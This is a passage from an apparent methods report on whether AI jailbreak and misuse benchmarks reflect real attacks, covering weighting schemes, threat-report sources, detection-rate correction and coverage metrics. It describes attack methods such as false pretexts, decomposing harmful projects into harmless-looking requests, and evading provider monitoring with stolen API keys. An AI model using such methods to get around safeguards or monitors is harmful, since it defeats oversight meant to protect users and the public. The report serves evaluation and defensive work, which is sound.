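$$\mathbb E_P[h]=\sum_x \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,Q(x)\,h(x)\;\le\; M\,\mathbb E_Q[h]$$

If no attack is more than ten times as common in reality as in the test, the real harm rate is at most ten times the rate under *Q*. In the chatbot example, *Q* includes no pretexts, so *M* has no finite value and this limit no longer applies.

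A tester can link a score to real attacks by drawing the test items from real attempts. The tester can also measure the success rate for each kind of attack and weight the results by how common each kind is, provided the items of each kind resemble the real ones. Engineers who test self-driving cars and aircraft use a similar method called importance sampling, which *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains. They simulate dangerous situations more often than these occur in reality, then adjust the results using a model of the real probabilities.

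This is harder for misuse because attackers abandon methods that stop working, whereas the wind does not change in response to an aircraft's design. If the publisher's chatbot learned to detect fake proofreaders, readers would try something else, and *P* would change.

There is also little public data for estimating *P*. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' queries. But those queries represent ordinary use, and a good set of attacks should look different. As Kaur acknowledges, the comparison therefore doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks.

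### Frequency, harm and the worst case

Even with complete records of real attacks, a tester would have to decide how much each attack should count. The three main options are to weight attacks by how often they occur, weight them by the harm they would do, or look for the worst attack a capable adversary could find.

Suppose the publisher's logs show three kinds of attempt. Plain questions make up 90% of attempts and succeed 1% of the time. False pretexts make up 9% and succeed 20% of the time. The remaining 1% are patient campaigns by people who want to publish the ending of a novel before its release, and these succeed 60% of the time. A leaked ending does 100 times as much harm as spoiling the book for one reader. For each kind of attempt *k*, let *f* be its share of attempts, *r* its success rate and *h* the harm from one success. The three figures are

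$$\sum_k f_k r_k = 3.3\%,\qquad \frac{\sum_k f_k h_k r_k}{\sum_k f_k h_k}\approx 32\%,\qquad \max_k r_k = 60\%$$

All three describe the same chatbot on the same day. The last is only a lower bound on the true worst case, since someone may find a better attack than any in the logs.

| Target | Decision it serves | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks weighted by frequency | Monitoring a live service | A fair sample of real attempts |
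| Attacks weighted by harm | Setting priorities for safety work | The same sample, plus estimates of harm |
| The worst attack a capable adversary could find | Deciding whether to release a model | A skilled search under realistic conditions |

Monitoring should weight attacks by frequency because its aim is to track what is happening on the service now. If the weighted rate doubles in a month, either the safeguards have weakened or people have changed what they attempt. That rate would be a poor basis for a release decision, since the campaigns to leak an ending contribute only 0.6 of its 3.3 percentage points.

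Harm weighting helps a team decide what to fix first. In *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) propose multiplying the severity of a harm by the probability that someone could carry it out with the model's response. They assume that this probability falls as the money, skill and equipment required go up. They used a language model to rate these requirements for harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, and people checked some of the ratings. The average was 1.35 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.13 in WildChat, both collections of real conversations. The average across four benchmarks, including AdvBench and HarmBench, was about 1.47 times as high.

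The models that Chen and colleagues tested were more likely to refuse to help with costly projects, such as building a nuclear weapon, than with cheap and easy harms. A benchmark with too many requests for costly projects could therefore make a model look better at refusing than it is in everyday use. However, automated moderation tools picked out the harmful conversations and may have missed well-disguised ones. The formula also leaves out how often people attempt each harm and whether they could have managed without the model, both of which someone setting priorities would need to add.

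The worst case matters most for release because adversaries can start searching as soon as they have access, and one of them can share a successful method with the rest. Testers often report a weaker result as the worst case. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran 36 variants of one jailbreak against Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, using 100 HarmBench requests. The average variant succeeded on 16% of the requests and the best on 81%, but for every request, at least one variant succeeded. Reporting only the best variant would therefore understate the success rate of an adversary with time to try all 36.

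### When a test need not resemble real attacks

A red teamer could object that comparing tests with real attacks is the wrong way to judge them. Attackers look for whatever works, so testers should too. The attack that matters most may be one nobody has used yet, which is why a bank would be careless to test its vault only against methods from past burglaries.

An attack doesn't have to be typical to prove that a failure exists. If the publisher says that no reader can get its chatbot to reveal an ending, one reproducible conversation that does so proves the publisher wrong, however strange the conversation. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from their argument because its purpose is to find examples. Corso and colleagues likewise treat finding a failure as a separate task from estimating the probability of failure.

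The attack still has to be possible for the adversary being considered. A jailbreak that requires access to the chatbot's internal settings doesn't show what an ordinary user can do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) recommends that researchers give at least one realistic example of any set of attack rules they study for security reasons. They can meet this modest requirement without imitating typical traffic.

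The objection fails when the claim is about a rate. Software engineers had this argument in the 1990s, and *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) analysed it mathematically. The paper compared debug testing, which looks for faults, with operational testing, which feeds a program the inputs it is likely to meet in use. Either method could leave the program more reliable after repairs, depending on the program's faults. But debug testing gave no defensible estimate of how reliable the program was, and testers could spend their effort on faults that almost never mattered in practice. Operational testing could provide an estimate if its inputs were representative of actual use.

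Automated searches also tend to settle on one failure, such as the most likely or most severe, and leave the others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). If a red team reports success in 30% of its attempts, that figure may reflect how the team searched more than what users will experience.

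Comparisons between models fail for a similar reason unless the searches for attacks were equally thorough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that red-teaming results can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds they attempt and which tools the model can use. A model that withstood four specialists for a week may be weaker than one that forty specialists took ten days to break.

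Kaur explains how to judge whether a red team's failure to break a model is evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. Its failure to break a new model is then useful evidence, because failure is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If the team would instead break 85% of safe models, failure is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model. The team's success rate on unsafe models is the same in both cases, so judging the evidence also requires its success rate on safe ones.

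To estimate how often it would catch an unsafe model, a red team has to attack a model it already knows to be unsafe. Kaur found that developers almost never report the result. The number of prompts can't replace this check, because an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

The objection is also a better defence of red teaming than of benchmarks. A red team can change its approach when the model resists, whereas a benchmark's attacks are fixed, and publishing them gives developers time to deal with every one. Anyone who defends an unrepresentative benchmark as a worst-case test therefore has to show that its items are strong attacks on the model in question. Some red teams don't rely on this defence. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, describes the aim as emulating real-world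 attacks on complete systems, and a team with that aim needs evidence that its attacks are realistic.

### A claim written out in full

Suppose a developer tests a chat service with the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, and the model complies with two. The developer might be tempted to write that the service is "98% safe". A statement that the evidence could support would be longer:

> We sent each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests to our public chat service once, in English, with the service's usual instructions and no jailbreak. The model complied with two. A language model judged whether each response gave the harmful help requested, and we publish the judge's error rates on responses from the model we tested. The score estimates how often the service complies with single, direct requests in the categories that JailbreakBench took from OpenAI's usage policies. Every request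 counts equally, whatever its real frequency or the harm it could do. We use the score to look for large changes in refusals between versions of the service tested in the same way. We do not use it to estimate how often real misuse succeeds or to decide whether a model is safe to release, because the test did not include jailbreaks, repeated attempts or harmful projects split into harmless-looking requests, and we have not compared its requests with the attacks that people make on our service.

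## Building a record of real attacks and allowing for what it misses

To compare JailbreakBench's requests with real attacks, a developer needs a list of real attacks, but nobody has a complete one. Providers, security firms, journalists and researchers each record the cases that reach them, and easily noticed attacks reach them far more often than well-hidden ones. Anyone who builds a record from these sources therefore has to work out which kinds of attack are missing and, where possible, how many.

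### How a case enters each source

A case in a provider's threat report usually begins when a classifier or an investigator notices a suspicious account. Investigators look for related accounts, ban them and decide whether to publish. Providers generally count operations rather than individual requests. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one cluster of accounts that promoted a fake think tank. OpenAI reported on just over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. The published cases are a tiny selection of what providers catch, given how many accounts they ban.

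Security firms often start from the victim's side. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from Gemini, Google's model, with the work of Mandiant, its incident-response business. Investigators who have only the attacker's tools may have to guess whether AI helped to make them. Google's analysts found a criminal group's script for bypassing two-factor authentication and concluded that a model, though probably not Gemini, had helped to write it. Their evidence was the script's textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and invented severity score, all of which a more careful criminal would have removed.

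A provider's report can sometimes fill such gaps, as Anthropic's did for the hotel wifi attacks that Microsoft had already described.

Verizon's annual survey of data breaches pools cases from its own investigators, law enforcement, forensic firms and cyber insurers. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the contributors change from year to year. Between the last two editions, recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while the total for the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from noise and changes in who contributed.

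The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who mainly send in news articles for editors to review. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people, most of whom submit articles they happen to read. The OECD's automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses a language model to sort groups of news stories into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated material. It processes news in four-day windows, so later coverage of an event can become a new entry. When Mengesha and colleagues checked its 2025 entries on chatbots and self-harm, they found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

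Conversations enter public chat logs such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M whether or not anyone notices harm. But users knew that researchers might keep what they typed, so anyone planning a fraud had good reason to go elsewhere. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) covers a more relevant group, people who use AI agents for hands-on security work. Its logs include failed steps and changes of plan, which threat reports seldom describe in full. However, a hired tester and an intruder can give an agent the same commands, so readers can't always tell from the logs whether a session was a real attack.

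The table compares the main sources. The figures for Verizon and the two incident databases come from Mengesha and colleagues.

| Source | Size and period | What one record is | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest threat report | Case studies from seven harm areas, December 2025 to August 2026 | An operation or the group behind it | Ordinary misuse |
| OpenAI's threat reports | More than 40 networks, February 2024 to October 2025 | A network of accounts | What the same people do with other models |
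| Google's threat tracker | Case studies published through 2026 | An attacker, a campaign or a piece of malware | AI use that leaves no trace |
| Verizon's breach survey | More than 31,000 incidents, November 2024 to October 2025 | A security incident | Whether the attacker used AI |
| AI Incident Database | 1,460 incidents by mid-2026 | An event, or sometimes several related events | Harm that nobody wrote about |
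| OECD monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by mid-2026 | A group of news stories | Harm that nobody wrote about, with some events counted repeatedly |
| WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | A million or more conversations each, collected from 2023 | A conversation | People who avoid services that publish their logs |

These records can't simply be added together. One Verizon incident may be a single stolen laptop, while one OpenAI network may have defrauded hundreds of people. Before combining sources, an assessor has to choose a common unit, such as one operation using one class of attack, and remove duplicates.

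### What the sources leave out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harmful event and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it to a person who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If 70% of cases got through each filter, only 12% would reach the database. Differences between cases also compound across the filters, so a dramatic case with a 90% chance at every stage is 34 times as likely to appear as a quiet one with a 50% chance.

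Failed attacks rarely enter the public record, because they leave no victim to complain and attackers don't report them. The record therefore provides some evidence of which attacks have worked, but very little of how often attacks work.

Press coverage favours harm that people can see. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 incidents from two collections of mostly press reports. It attributed 198 to malicious use, much of it involving deepfakes such as impersonations of executives, faked political videos and sexual images made without consent. Only 19 incidents involved a system misbehaving because of adversarial prompts. Jailbreaks could be more common than this count, because someone who receives a fraudulent email can't tell whether the sender had to trick a model into writing it.

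Fame also affects which incidents are recorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that incident databases contain too many cases involving large, English-speaking companies. The counts in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) depend on who publishes.

Provider reports have a different bias, because the companies choose notable cases. The reports are good evidence that an attack exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is. The amount of damage can also be uncertain. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the main evidence of how much one romance scam earned was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT.

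A provider also can't see what people do elsewhere. In another of OpenAI's cases, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned this only because the user came back. The status reports also described models running on the organisation's own computers, where no outside provider keeps logs.

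A provider may not know who is responsible for an attack, even on its own service. Anthropic describes a political hacker who worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model under a customer's account. The hacker mixed this traffic with the key owners' own, so the attacks appeared to come from legitimate customers. Providers also can't search conversations they have deleted or agreed not to keep.

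Much of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, including some published under other names. Verizon's analysis of how attackers use AI relies on 793 users whom Anthropic confirmed as breaking its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The 832 banned accounts in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* cover the same months plus one more, so the two groups are probably almost the same. Anthropic's threat reports draw on the same service. An assessor who treats these as three independent sources will be overconfident, because any attack Anthropic fails to detect is missing from all of them.

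### Correcting for attacks that nobody noticed

An assessor who knows what share of each kind of attack gets caught can easily correct for the attacks that are missed. Suppose, as an invented example, that in one month the publisher's monitoring system catches 120 attempts to get an ending out of the chatbot. Ninety are overt, meaning the reader just asks, and thirty are disguised, for instance as a question from a proofreader. The system catches 90% of overt attempts and 10% of disguised ones.

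For each kind of attack *k*, let *n* be the number caught and *d* the detection rate. The estimated total is

$$\hat N_k=\frac{n_k}{d_k},\qquad \hat N_{\text{overt}}=\frac{90}{0.9}=100,\qquad \hat N_{\text{disguised}}=\frac{30}{0.1}=300$$

Disguised attempts make up 25% of the log but 75% of the estimated total. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) gives the general principle that a count has to be scaled up more when each case is less likely to be caught.

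The correction can change how a benchmark score is interpreted. Suppose the chatbot reveals the ending in 2% of overt attempts and 40% of disguised ones. The overall success rate is then 11.5% with the mix of attempts in the log and 30.5% with the corrected mix.

The calculation assumes that every case in the log is a real attack. If ten of the thirty supposed impostors turn out to be proofreaders, the estimate for disguised attempts falls from 300 to 200. The correction also can't account for a kind of attack that never appears in the log. If there were 20 attempts of some kind and the system had a 10% chance of catching each, it would have a 12% chance of catching none, in which case the estimate would be zero.

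### Finding out the detection rate

Staff can measure a detection rate by sending known attacks to the service from ordinary accounts and counting how many the monitoring system catches. This takes little effort, but a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the system catches 10 of 100 disguised test attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 5% to 18%. The publisher's 30 logged cases could then mean a true total of anywhere from about 170 to 600.

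The planted attacks also have to resemble real ones. If the staff's impersonations are easier to detect than the readers', the system will catch a larger share of them, and the publisher will underestimate how many real attacks the system misses.

The other way is to audit a random sample of all conversations, including those the system let through. An audit covers real attempts, but it needs a huge sample when attacks are rare. If 400 of the publisher's million conversations a month are attacks, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about four. To find more, auditors can sample more heavily from conversations that the system scored as slightly suspicious, then give each one proportionally less weight to correct for its higher chance of selection. They still need to read some of the conversations that looked entirely innocent, because the best-disguised attacks will be among them, though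 the auditors may miss some of these too.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends either test data with known error rates or logs of near misses, which are failures caught before they did damage. Outside researchers usually need a provider's help with this, because they can plant attacks but can't see which ones the provider detects.

A provider has to repeat the measurement whenever it changes its monitoring. If an upgrade doubled the detection rate for disguised attempts from 10% to 20%, the publisher's log would show 60 such attempts instead of 30, even if readers behaved as before.

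### Estimating the total from two overlapping sources

Capture-recapture can estimate the size of a population when the detection rate is unknown. Biologists use it to count animals, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the simplest version. They catch, tag and release some animals, then catch a second group. If a fifth of the second group have tags, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of the population.

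For two lists with *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases, of which *n*₁₂ appear on both, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_{12}}$$

Suppose two companies list 60 and 40 operations, with 12 on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. The lists contain 88 different operations between them, so about 112 are on neither list.

This works only if appearing on one list doesn't change an operation's chance of appearing on the other. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) gives two reasons it might. The people who keep the lists may communicate, or something about the events may link the lists. AI companies do communicate. For example, Anthropic shares its findings with industry partners, who can then look for the same attackers. If such tips raised the overlap from 12 to 24 while the lists stayed the same length, the estimate would fall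 from 200 to 100.

Dependence can also push the estimate up. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) gives the example of hospital and police records of injured children, where a case on one list is less likely to be on the other. An attacker who uses only one company's model won't appear in another company's logs. If such attackers reduced the overlap to four, the estimate would rise to 600.

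Even when the lists are independent, the estimate can be too low if some attacks are easier to catch than others. Suppose the publisher installs a second monitoring system that works separately but has the same strengths and weaknesses as the first. Each catches 90 of the 100 overt attempts and 30 of the 300 disguised ones. On average, both catch the same 81 overt attempts and three disguised ones. For all attempts together, the formula gives 120 × 120 / 84, or about 171, when there were really 400. Nearly all the overlap is overt attempts, so the systems seem to have caught most of the attempts.

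Separate calculations for the two kinds give the right totals, 100 and 300. But the estimate of 300 depends on only three shared cases. It would be 450 with two and 225 with four. The publisher also has to know in advance which differences between attacks matter. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that wrongly assuming equal chances of capture can bias the estimate in arbitrary ways.

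Capture-recapture doesn't work with sources that copy from one another. Researchers building *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accident records, dropped a planned capture-recapture check against two global lists because they had already merged both lists into their collection. Any overlap would partly reflect their own copying, which no statistical adjustment for dependence could correct.

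The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor have a similar problem, since both rely on press articles, probably many of the same ones. When journalists write about a provider's threat report, the same case can enter all three sources. Capture-recapture is more promising inside one company, which could, for example, compare the cases flagged by an automated classifier with those reported in public complaints, provided that neither source leads to reports in the other.

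### What to report when the detection rate is unknown

Most people who build an attack record from public sources will have no detection rates. They can still publish the raw counts for each source and show how much the missing cases could change the results.

Suppose a share *s* of the recorded attacks are disguised, and a share *ρ* of all attacks are missing from the record. At one extreme, none of the missing attacks are disguised. At the other, all of them are. The true share therefore lies in the range

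$$(1-\rho)\,s\;\le\; s_{\text{true}}\;\le\;(1-\rho)\,s+\rho$$

In the publisher's log, *s* is 25%. If a tenth of all attempts are missing, the true share is between 22.5% and 32.5%. If 70% are missing, as in the invented example, it is between 7.5% and 77.5%. *Quantifying Automation Risk* recommends bounds of this type for incident databases, using a method developed by the economist Charles Manski. The second range is disappointingly wide, but it shows that the log's 25% can't be taken as the share among all attempts.

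A break-even figure is often more useful. If there were 100 overt attempts, catching 30 disguised ones would imply that disguised attempts were more common whenever the system catches fewer than 30% of them. The publisher may not know the exact rate but may have good reason to think it is below 30%.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when experts can't agree, or when their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Trends are easier to estimate than totals because a bias that stays constant cancels out. Even so, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, or in deepfake scams.

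### Sharing logs and reporting incidents

Providers could answer many of these questions by releasing their logs, but they have good reasons not to. The logs contain private conversations, stolen data and the names of victims. They may also show which attacks got past the safeguards.

Reports about individual incidents raise a smaller version of the same problem. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to propose what a report on an attack against an AI agent should contain. The list includes what the agent read and stored, the tools it used, whose permissions it had and how far it acted without human approval. Investigators need these details to reconstruct an attack, but disclosing them can expose personal data and trade secrets. An attacker might even break into a system to force its owner to disclose confidential information, or might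 learn what the reports record and plan around it.

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports use fixed categories instead of written accounts, with each category broad enough to contain several cases. An unusual combination of narrow categories could identify the victim. But broad categories may also put attacks that need different tests under one heading, which would make a benchmark harder to check.

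Current laws will not produce a public attack record. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but a company need not report a hijacked agent unless it causes one of the specified kinds of harm. The authorities that receive the reports have no duty to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few leading developers and the most serious events, and neither requires public disclosure of those events.

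Companies may also delete logs before anyone discovers an attack. The AI Act requires them to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but an attacker who gradually plants material in an agent's memory may go unnoticed for longer.

Other proposals try to improve voluntary reporting. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) calls for regular audits of incident databases to find inconsistent and misclassified entries. MITRE is developing a confidential repository that Li and colleagues think could make the record more representative. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, which combines compulsory and voluntary reports, removes identifying details and protects those who file reports from punishment.

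A report meant for checking benchmarks could be much shorter than one meant for investigators. It would need to include the class of attack, the attacker's access, the number of attempts, whether the safeguards stopped them and how the case was discovered. Providers would have to report failed attempts as well as successful ones, because both are needed to calculate a success rate. Recording how each case was discovered would help later researchers judge which attacks the same detection methods were likely to miss.

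## Measuring how much of the attack record a benchmark covers

To compare a benchmark with an attack record, an assessor has to describe both in the same terms. JailbreakBench sorts its items under headings from OpenAI's usage policies, while a threat report usually describes one operation. The assessor therefore labels every test item and every attack in the record using one set of categories, a step researchers call coding, and compares the results.

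### Deciding what counts as one attack

An attack can be a request (one message to a model), a session (one conversation) or an operation (everything a person or group does towards one aim). Suppose 100 readers each ask the publisher's chatbot one blunt question, while another person sends 300 messages in a campaign to publish an ending early. The campaign makes up 75% of the requests but only about 1% of the operations.

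Requests are the natural unit for measuring how often a model refuses. But a coder who reads them one at a time will miss decomposition, in which an attacker splits a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. Coding whole sessions reveals more of the plan, unless the attacker starts a new conversation for each piece. Coding whole operations reveals all of it, but few operations are public, and most benchmark items are single requests.

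If the assessor counts each operation once per class of attack it used, a long campaign counts no more than a short one that used the same classes.

### Labelling test items and real attacks

The labels need to cover at least the attacker's aim, method and access, the number of steps and any disguise. Here they are for one of the publisher's fifty test items and one attempt from its logs:

| Field | Test item | Logged attempt |
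|---|---|---|
| Aim | Learn who the murderer is | Learn who the murderer is |
| Method | Asks directly | Rules out one suspect at a time |
| Access | Public chatbot | Public chatbot |
| Steps | One message | Six messages |
| Disguise | None | Poses as a proofreader |

If the publisher recorded only aims, it would count the logged attempt as covered. Comparing all five fields shows that the test item matches the attempt only on aim and access.

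Assessors can borrow an existing classification scheme, but they will have to choose between several. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database hosts one for the causes of failures and another for the resulting harms. A scheme based on harm would group a fraudulent email with a faked phone call from a relative, although testing for them requires quite different benchmark items. For cyberattacks, most researchers use ATT&CK.

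The assessor should write down any scheme's definitions before counting anything, because someone who already knows where a benchmark is weak could draw the categories to hide it. The definitions also need rules for borderline cases. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, compared six public benchmarks with the attacks described in 932 research papers. They sorted the attacks into 507 types and placed each type in a 24-cell grid of four targets by six kinds of technique. They classed an attack as a safety bypass if it succeeds once the model writes something harmful, such as malware code, and as hijacking if the model also has to do something, such as run the code.

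Coders have to classify an attack by what it does, because names are unreliable. Iyer and colleagues found 29 names for the automated jailbreak that Zou and colleagues introduced with AdvBench.

Some test items only partly match a real attack. *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) compared intrusion-detection datasets with 68 ATT&CK techniques. It classed a match as direct if the labelled traffic carried out the core of the technique, and as indirect if the traffic showed only a side effect or a partial trace. An assessor who makes this distinction can report coverage with and without the indirect matches.

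Other attacks will fit no category in the scheme, and coders need a label for those too. *The Agent Incident Registry* marks records that fall outside its categories. Without such a label, coders have to force new attacks into existing categories, and the record will appear to contain fewer new kinds of attack than it does.

### Checking that coders agree

Two people should code the same sample separately, and the assessor should publish how often they agreed before they discussed their differences. The raw percentage can flatter them when one label is very common, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa as well:

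$$\kappa=\frac{A_o-A_e}{1-A_e}$$

Here *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders each classify 100 attempts on the chatbot as 90 overt and 10 disguised. They agree on 84 of the overt attempts and four of the disguised ones, so the raw agreement is 88%. Chance would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, which makes kappa only 0.33. Most of the agreement is on the easy, overt attempts. Of the 16 attempts that at least one coder called disguised, they agree on four.

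Two annotators in Iyer and colleagues' study coded the same 115 attacks and chose the same grid cell 86.1% of the time. Their kappa for the 507 detailed types was 0.70, which is respectable for so many categories.

Expert coding of a large record is expensive. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) used language models as annotators because having several experts relabel everything was impractical. *Mind the Gap* (2025), another comparison of intrusion datasets with ATT&CK, describes a method in which two models code independently and the assessor adopts the more cautious answer when they disagree. This protects against overstating coverage unless both models make the same mistake, so people still need to check a sample.

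Iyer and colleagues used Google's Gemini for most of their classification, and human reviewers judged its choices correct for 92% of a sample of 200 attacks. When Claude classified the same 200 attacks, it chose the same target as Gemini for 94.5% but the same cell for only 80.5%. Their figures for whole targets are therefore more reliable than those for single cells.

Coding errors distort the measured shares of rare categories most. Suppose one category makes up half the record, and coders misclassify 2% of its attacks into a category whose true share is 0.7%. The rare category's share more than doubles, to 1.7%, while the common one's falls only from 50% to 49%.

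### Coverage, distance and the reweighted rate

Once both sides have labels, the assessor needs four numbers for each category *i*: its share of the attack record (*p*ᵢ), its share of the benchmark (*q*ᵢ), its number of test items (*n*ᵢ) and the success rate on those items (*a*ᵢ). Three measures follow:

$$C=\sum_{i:\,n_i\ge k}p_i,\qquad D=\frac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|,\qquad R=\sum_i p_i a_i$$

*C* is coverage, the share of the record in categories with at least *k* test items. *D* is the total variation distance between the record and the benchmark, which is 0 when they have the same mix of attacks and 1 when they share no categories. *R* is the reweighted success rate, an estimate of the success rate on the benchmark if its mix matched the record's.

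Take an invented benchmark of 100 items in four categories:

| Category | Share of record (*p*) | Share of benchmark (*q*) | Success rate (*a*) | *q* × *a* | *p* × *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| False pretext | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Plain request | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Automated jailbreak | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
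| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.100 | 0.276 |

The attack success rate on the benchmark is 10%, but it rises to 27.6% when the categories are reweighted to match real attacks. This is because half of the real attacks are in the category where the model does worst, while half of the test items are in the one where it does best. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of existing benchmarks, criticises treating observed frequencies as probabilities. Reading the 10% as the chance that a real attack succeeds would be that mistake.

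The distance is half the sum of 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.45, or 0.60, so the benchmark's author would have to replace 60 of the 100 items to match the record. A large distance matters only if success rates differ between categories. The gap between the reported and reweighted rates can't exceed the distance times the difference between the highest and lowest success rates. Here that limit is 0.60 × 0.38, or about 23 percentage points, and the actual gap is 17.6 points.

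If the benchmark had no decomposition items, the reweighted rate could be anywhere from 7.6% to 57.6%, because the other three categories contribute 7.6 points and decomposition could add anything from 0 to 50. The width of this range equals the share of the record that the benchmark doesn't test. The benchmark's own success rate would be six in 90, or 6.7%, which is below the bottom of the range.

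Reweighting can correct a poor mix, but the result is less precise when common attacks have few items. In the full example, most of the estimate depends on the ten decomposition items. If the items in each category are a random sample of that kind of attack, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(R)=\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\,\frac{a_i(1-a_i)}{n_i}}\approx 0.087$$

This gives a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. Dividing the same 100 items among the categories in proportion to the attack record would reduce it to about 8 points. The items in each category still have to resemble the real attacks in that category.

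Coverage depends heavily on *k*. The invented benchmark has 10, 10, 30 and 50 items in its four categories. When *k* is 10, its coverage is 100%. When *k* is 20, only plain requests and automated jailbreaks qualify, so coverage drops to 20%.

Ten items are very few for measuring a success rate. Four successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%, and getting the margin of error down to ten points can take nearly 100 items. Ten may still be enough to show that a serious weakness exists. Before looking at the item counts, the assessor should choose *k* to suit the claim.

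### The same benchmarks at 25% and 80%

Iyer and colleagues, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted a cell of their grid as fully covered if a benchmark tested at least five methods in it or had a dedicated set of tests, and as partly covered if it tested one to four. HarmBench, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another prompt-injection test, together fully or partly covered six of the 24 cells, or 25%. But those six cells contain about 80% of the 507 attack types. The four fully covered cells make up 17% of the grid and contain about 55% of the types.

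Neither set of figures estimates the share of real attacks that the benchmarks cover. The types come mainly from research papers, and the team added 106 that none of its papers mentioned. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because the number of types in a cell partly reflects what researchers like to study. That objection is fair, but counting cells gives equal weight to all 24, including five to which the team assigned no attack types. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test one of those five, stealing information through planted instructions, so an empty cell doesn't mean nobody has tried the attack.

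Their most useful finding, which doesn't depend on the weights, is that none of the six benchmarks they examined tests attacks that overload an AI system or run up its owner's bill. Yet published attacks of this kind have made models generate up to 46 times as much reasoning text.

Security teams face a similar problem with ATT&CK, where they often mark a technique as covered if a detection rule carries its label. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, asks whether such a rule can reliably detect the technique, and whether it detects every meaningful way of carrying it out. MITRE's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, a case study of 144 detection rules, concluded that the labels alone don't show the depth or quality of coverage.

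Near-duplicate items inflate a benchmark's coverage in the same way, so an assessor should merge them before applying *k*.

### A year of banned accounts

The best public source of values for *p* in the formulas is the analysis of 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues published in June 2026. It covers only cyberattacks in which someone used Anthropic's models. The researchers took the attack methods from a summary of each account's activity and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK.

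This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques across all 14 of ATT&CK's tactics. The average of 16.7 observations per account is close to the median of 16 different techniques, so each technique appears to be counted once per account, however often the account used it.

| ATT&CK category | What the attacker wanted help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Develop Capabilities | Writing malware and other attack tools | 69% |
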